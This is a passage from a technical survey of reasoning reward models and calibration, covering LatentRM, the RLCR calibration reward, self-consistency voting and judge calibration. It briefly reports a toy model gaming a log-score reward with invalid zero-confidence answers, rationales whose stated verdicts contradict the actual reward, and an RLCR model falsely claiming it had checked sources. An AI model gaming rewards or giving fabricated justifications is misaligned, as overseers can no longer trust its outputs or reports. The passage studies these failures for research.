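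They conclude that the scorer uses the rest of the rationale as evidence, rather than just echoing the written scores. They suggest that end-to-end training causes this, because the generator can concentrate on informative text without having to get its written scores right. The third rationale in the example above shows how this could work. It contains the decisive fact, but the generator gives that fact too little weight when writing the scores, and the scorer weighs it better.

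The same result means that readers can't rely on the rationale's conclusion. Someone checking the third rationale would see A at 7.0 and B at 7.5 and conclude that the reward model prefers B. But the policy in training would receive 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, and would learn to write responses like A. Nothing corrects this mismatch, because the written scores affect the objective only as context for later rewards. The rationale may still be instrumental even when its verdict contradicts the reward.

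The scorer may also be getting the right ranking without using the rationale, since it sees the responses and can judge them itself. In ordinary language-model judges, a trained readout can beat the judge's stated score even without a rationale. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 to rate news summaries without writing anything first. They recorded each model's activations just before the rating, a position similar to the one LatentRM uses, and trained a simple classifier to predict expert ratings from them. The classifier usually agreed with experts better than the model's own rating did. For Gemma's ratings of coherence, agreement rose from 0.500 to 0.679, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but for factual consistency it fell from 0.639 to 0.555.

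*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found a larger gap on LLMBar, a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The verdicts of 50 judges were right 45.6% of the time, while classifiers trained on the same judges' activations were right 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. With the influence of length, position and other surface features removed, the classifiers still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The classifiers had no advantage over the verdicts on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. LatentRM uses a rubric but compares several answers, so it isn't clear which result applies to it.

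Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish information that a classifier can decode from a model, parts of the model that influence its verdict, and information that the model actually used to reach that verdict. They establish the first two but not the third. Likewise, the recovery from wrong written scores shows that the right ranking is available where LatentRM reads its rewards, but not that the written evaluation supplied it.

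The comparison with the multitask model may not answer this objection, even though that model's scorer has the same design and also takes the responses as input, because the two generators probably make different mistakes. The multitask generator is trained to get its written scores right, so the cases it still gets wrong should be mostly hard ones. LatentRM's generator isn't trained to do this, so its wrong scores may include many easy cases. Suppose both scorers are right on 95% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones. If the multitask generator's scores are wrong on 2 easy pairs and 10 hard ones, its scorer recovers about 58% of them. If LatentRM's are wrong on 20 easy pairs and the same 10 hard ones, its scorer recovers 80%, without making any better use of the text.

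### What keeps the rationale readable and honest

Apart from the format rule, LatentRM's training has no term that favors ordinary language. The rule requires the expected tags and scores but doesn't check whether the text between them makes sense. The KL penalty that Lee and colleagues report for the baselines would have provided some protection against drift away from ordinary language.

The rationales probably stayed readable, because the generator started as a model that writes normal prose and trained for only about 340 updates at a low learning rate. The scorer started as a copy of the same model, so it was already suited to reading prose. Longer training would give the two networks more opportunity to develop a private code, as the early word-selecting models did. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether people can follow the rationales.

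Even readable rationales can contain bad reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that a reward for correct verdicts depends only on how often the judge is right overall, so two judges can get the same reward with very different rationales. LatentRM's reward is somewhat more informative because the scorer assigns a separate probability after each rationale, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether the rationale is sound.

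Sun and colleagues propose a measure called decision support, which could check whether a rationale justifies LatentRM's rewards. Each criterion gets a weight and a range of values from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better), based on what the rationale establishes. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and a range of 0.5 to 1, while clarity has a weight of 0.3 and keeps the full range of −1 to 1 because the rationale never discusses it. The worst case for A is then 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05. Because this is above zero, the rationale supports choosing A whatever the truth about clarity. To test LatentRM, a researcher would take the verdict from the rewards instead of the written scores. Low decision support would mean the text doesn't justify the ranking the policy learns from.

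LatentRM trains partly on HelpSteer3, so researchers could also compare its rationales with the experts' explanations in that dataset, as Wang and colleagues did for other judges. They also found that training a judge only on verdicts moved it from citing concrete evidence toward making vague claims, such as saying that some code has a logical error without saying where. It isn't known whether LatentRM's generator changes in the same way. Its scorer might reward a precise description of the error if that makes the ranking more certain, or it might not need one because it receives the code as input.

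Calibration is also untested. LatentRM's better log-likelihood is encouraging, but log-likelihood depends on both accuracy and calibration. The generator is prompted to keep its written scores calibrated to real differences in quality, but training doesn't enforce this.

Lee and colleagues describe reading the rewards from a generated rationale at scoring time and mention no averaging over several. In the Python example, a single rationale would put A ahead by 2.0 or 1.0, or behind by 0.4. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate AI agents operating computers, found that rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts. Overall accuracy hardly moved, but a policy in training learns from the individual verdicts. Yuan and colleagues report that a majority vote over five written evaluations raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 65.0% to 68.1%.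 That gain is larger than LatentRM's lead over the multitask model on either benchmark, so averaging may improve accuracy more than the change of objective does, though it would multiply the compute needed to write rationales.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Lee and colleagues didn't test how editing the rationales changes the rewards, which is the experiment most likely to settle how the scorer recovers from wrong scores. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LatentGRM, their judge that reasons in vectors instead of text. For 398 pairs of responses, they changed one criterion in the rubric to favor a particular response, and made a second version that only reworded it. The changed criterion moved the judge's log-odds toward the favored response by an average of 4.58, much more than the rewording did.

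That shift could have come directly from the rubric in the prompt. They therefore restored the original rubric and inserted the vectors that the judge had produced under the changed one. The log-odds still moved by 2.75, so the vectors accounted for much of the effect.

For LatentRM, a researcher could take pairs where the written scores are wrong and the rewards are right, keep the question, the responses and the scorer fixed, and change only the rationale. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) helps in choosing the changes. It separates encoded reasoning, where the useful information is in a hidden convention that paraphrasing destroys, from post-hoc reasoning, where the model didn't need the text at all. The possible explanations then predict different results:

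| Change to the rationale | Scorer uses the stated evidence | Scorer uses a hidden code | Scorer judges the responses itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | Little change | Large change | Little change |
| Reverse the decisive finding, with as few other changes as possible | Large change in the expected direction | Little or erratic change | Little change |
| Replace it with neutral text in the same format | Recovery mostly disappears | Recovery mostly disappears | Recovery remains |

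In the Python example, the third rationale gives A a lead of 1.0. The researcher would change "B loses the order" to "B keeps the order". If this changed the lead to −1.5 but a paraphrase left it near 1.0, the scorer would be using the stated evidence. If neither edit changed the lead, the scorer would probably have found the flaw in B's code without the rationale. Running the same edits on the multitask model would show whether end-to-end training made the scorer rely more on the text.

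The scorer also receives the code, so it might disregard the false statement that B keeps the order even if it normally relies on the rationale. Changing the priorities in the rubric avoids this problem, because no fact about the responses contradicts a rubric that puts clear explanation first. A heavily edited rationale may also be unlike anything the scorer was trained on. The paraphrases help control for this, as would rationales that the generator writes under a changed rubric.

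The written scores need a separate check, because even if the edits showed that the scorer relies on the stated evidence, a reader of the third rationale would still conclude that B is better. Swapping the written scores while leaving the evaluations unchanged would show how much those scores influence the later rewards. The first reward can't change, because the scorer computes it before reaching any written score. A developer who wants people to audit LatentRM could then show them the evaluation with the scorer's rewards instead of the generator's written scores.

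## RLCR: adding a reward for calibrated confidence

LatentRM's objective contains a log-probability, which rewards the model for reporting its real uncertainty. Reinforcement learning on checked answers contains no such term.

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability based on the actual outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums up proper rules with the phrase "honesty is the best policy". *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory and the best-known examples. The logarithmic score is the log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome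 counted as 1 or 0. Both are strictly proper.

A reward of 1 or 0 for a sampled answer isn't proper, because, as in the first section, it favors certainty. Suppose a model faces yes-or-no questions on which, as far as it can tell, "yes" is right 60% of the time:

| Probability of answering "yes" | Expected 0–1 reward | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.52 | −0.673 |
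| 80% | 0.56 | −0.778 |
| 100% | 0.60 | −∞ |

The 0–1 reward is highest when the model always gives its best guess, and expressing doubt doesn't increase it. "Yes, but I'm only 60% sure" earns the same as "certainly yes", and "I don't know" earns 0.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

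### The reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a proper scoring rule to the correctness reward. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

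If the answer is right with probability p, the average of (q − c)² is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so

expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The confidence appears only in the last term, which is best at q = p. What remains is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the example above, "yes" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, "yes" with a confidence of 1 earns 0.20, and "no" with a confidence of 0.4 earns 0.16. (Any single answer is simply right or wrong, so p here is the success rate across questions that the model can't tell apart.)

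Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the correctness term, the easiest way to be calibrated is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without that term, its accuracy fell to zero.

The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with the correctness term. A model that is 60% sure and says so has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above about 65%. In a toy task of predicting random draws from five options, the log version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while the Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy. On real questions, the log version avoided this failure but did slightly worse than the Brier version.

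JEPO and LatentRM can use the logarithm without this risk because the dataset fixes the label they score. In RLCR, the model picks the answer and then predicts whether it is correct, so it could pick an answer whose correctness is easy to predict.

### Accuracy and calibration error

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed both needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. The other training set had 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

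They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The out-of-domain columns below average six other tests for the models trained on HotpotQA and five for those trained on math:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
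| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| None, tested on math | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Math, correctness reward | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
| Math, RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

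RLCR lowered in-domain accuracy by at most about a point and greatly reduced the calibration error. It matched or beat the classifier, which requires a second large model. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning slightly favors RLCR, because ordinary training doesn't include confidence estimates and the researchers had to elicit them at test time. The ordinarily trained HotpotQA model gave almost every answer a confidence near 1, which is why its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate.

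A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 0.62 has an ECE of about zero and an average Brier score of 0.235. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore comes from no longer claiming certainty, and much less from recognizing which answers are wrong. RLCR gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time (its AUROC). The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers did slightly better, at 72%, although its ECE was 0.36.

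*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that a calibration reward lowered ECE without improving AUROC. Before training, the model nearly always stated one of a few confidence values, so it rarely sampled low ones, and the reward can't reinforce a value that the model never samples. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) similarly found that confidences written as text collapse to a handful of values. Its method instead reads the confidence from the model's output distribution, so the calibration loss can adjust it directly.

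Outside its training domain, the RLCR model was underconfident on some datasets and overconfident on others, which the averages don't show. After training on HotpotQA, it answered 91.3% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been far too cautious. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, it was far too confident, with 12.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.34. When it gave several contradictory answers to one question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1. The method also helped less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

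### Whether reasoning about uncertainty helped

Damani and colleagues tested the effects of the reward and the written analysis separately. On HotpotQA, telling the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model scored 0.09 when told to skip the analysis and 0.03 when it wrote one. Out of domain, skipping the analysis raised RLCR's ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. The analysis helped, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The RLCR comparisons may also overstate the analysis's benefit, because the model had always written one during training and the format without it was unfamiliar.

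Another experiment tested whether the analysis contains information about correctness by training classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. Some classifiers were given the ordinary model's output, and others were given RLCR's output with the confidence removed. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with RLCR's output, but it made little difference at 7 billion, the size of the model itself. A large enough classifier can apparently judge the solution without the analysis. The two sets of classifiers were also given different solutions, so the analysis may not explain all of the advantage at the smaller sizes.

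In math the analyses were often generic. One problem was to find how many different movies five friends saw. They watched 91 in total, counting repeats, including 5 that all five saw, 3 that exactly three saw and 2 that exactly two saw. The right answer is 91 − 20 − 6 − 2 = 63. The model subtracted only the 20, claiming that this covered the other overlaps, and answered 71. Its analysis described the approach as reasonable and raised a doubt about the problem's wording, but did not identify the mistake.

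Fine-tuning the model beforehand on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 made its own analyses more specific and raised AUROC in math from 0.67 to 0.78, but lowered out-of-domain accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Agreement among sampled rationales

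Confidence can also come from sampling, without changing training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a majority vote over sampled rationales, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They noticed that agreement among the samples rose with accuracy and proposed using it to estimate uncertainty.

The share of sampled rationales that reach an answer estimates the model's own marginal probability for that answer. More samples make the estimate more precise, but they can't correct the probability. If a false belief leads 90% of a model's rationales to the same wrong answer, a thousand samples will give that answer a confidence close to 0.9.

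Likelihood training can make the marginal probability of an answer trustworthy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per question and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right. Models with only standard pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The proposed explanation relies on the log score used as the training loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it puts 70% on one answer, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. With a chain of thought it often can't, and calibration in math broke down. On GSM8K the models were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly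 always right but had only a modest lead over the others.

Training for reward tends to make the vote overconfident. If a model learns to always give the answer it considers 60% likely, all 50 samples will agree, and the vote will assign 100% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and the one fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but the one then trained on preferences was much worse.

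*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's samples agree on a wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less. Those runs used plain prompts. In a separate comparison, asking GPT-4.1 mini for step-by-step reasoning lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. GPT and some Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so comparing answers with another company's model is only a partial check.

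These are not reasoning-trained models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared answers with and without a long rationale from two Qwen3 models that can produce both, which keeps the weights the same. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, though many of the individual differences could be noise. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors were fewer but more alike, which made them harder to detect by voting.

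Stated confidence and agreement between samples seem to capture different information. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged the two for three reasoning models. In mathematics, the combined score reached an AUROC of 84.2% with two samples, compared with 81.4% for stated confidence alone and 79.4% for agreement alone with eight samples. AUROC measures ranking, so the combined score may still need rescaling to be read as a probability.

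It is less clear whether weighting votes by stated confidence improves on a plain majority vote. Damani and colleagues found that it did for RLCR. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a gain of only half a point on trivia questions, and none of Althoubi's 280 tests of weighted voting showed a reliable gain, though Althoubi's models were not trained with a calibration reward.

### Reward models that reason

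Few calibration results exist for reward models that write rationales. Generative verifiers average their probability of "Yes" over many checks, and LatentRM reports log-likelihoods, but neither shows that judgments scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that the reports on several leading generative judges, including those behind DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, don't state whether the scores are calibrated.

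The closest work on judges that reason is *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which describes such judges as overconfident. To correct this, it uses a linear classifier, trained with the Brier score, that estimates the judge's confidence from its internal activations. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) presents a counterpart of RLCR for judges, using reinforcement learning with a Brier reward to match the distribution of people's preferences. It reports no loss of accuracy on questions with objective answers.

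*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a generative judge (2026) whose reward includes a "calibration" term, but that term measures the distance between predicted and recorded helpfulness scores. All the sampled verdicts agreed in 78% of training groups, so estimating confidence by counting votes would have given complete confidence on most pairs.

The most reliable calibration figures come from judges whose scores are read directly as probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that training cut ECE on RewardBench from 26.7% to 5.2% and raised accuracy from 69.6% to 90.9%. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge built by their own company, measuring its calibration while another model was training against it. The judge writes no rationale, and its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for ordinary token probabilities from the same base model.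 Although well calibrated overall, the judge was overconfident on problems the trained model usually failed, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 but only 17% of answers were right.

### Good probabilities with bad reasons

Good calibration results for a reasoning judge would not show whether its rationales are good reasons. Suppose raters choose the longer response 70% of the time. A judge that always names the longer response as its rationale, and gives that response a probability of 0.7, is perfectly calibrated, but all its rationales are bad reasons. A probability averaged over several rationales can also be calibrated when some of them are bad reasons.

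The reasons given for a stated confidence are no more reliable. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, Damani and colleagues' RLCR model wrote that it would need to look up the winner, then gave a wrong name with a confidence of 0.25. The ordinary model gave a different wrong name with a confidence of 1. RLCR's low confidence was appropriate, but the model justified it by writing that the society's website and other reliable sources don't list the winner, though it had consulted none of them. The reward for that output is −0.25², or about −0.06, and it would have been the same if the model had written in its analysis that it didn't know.
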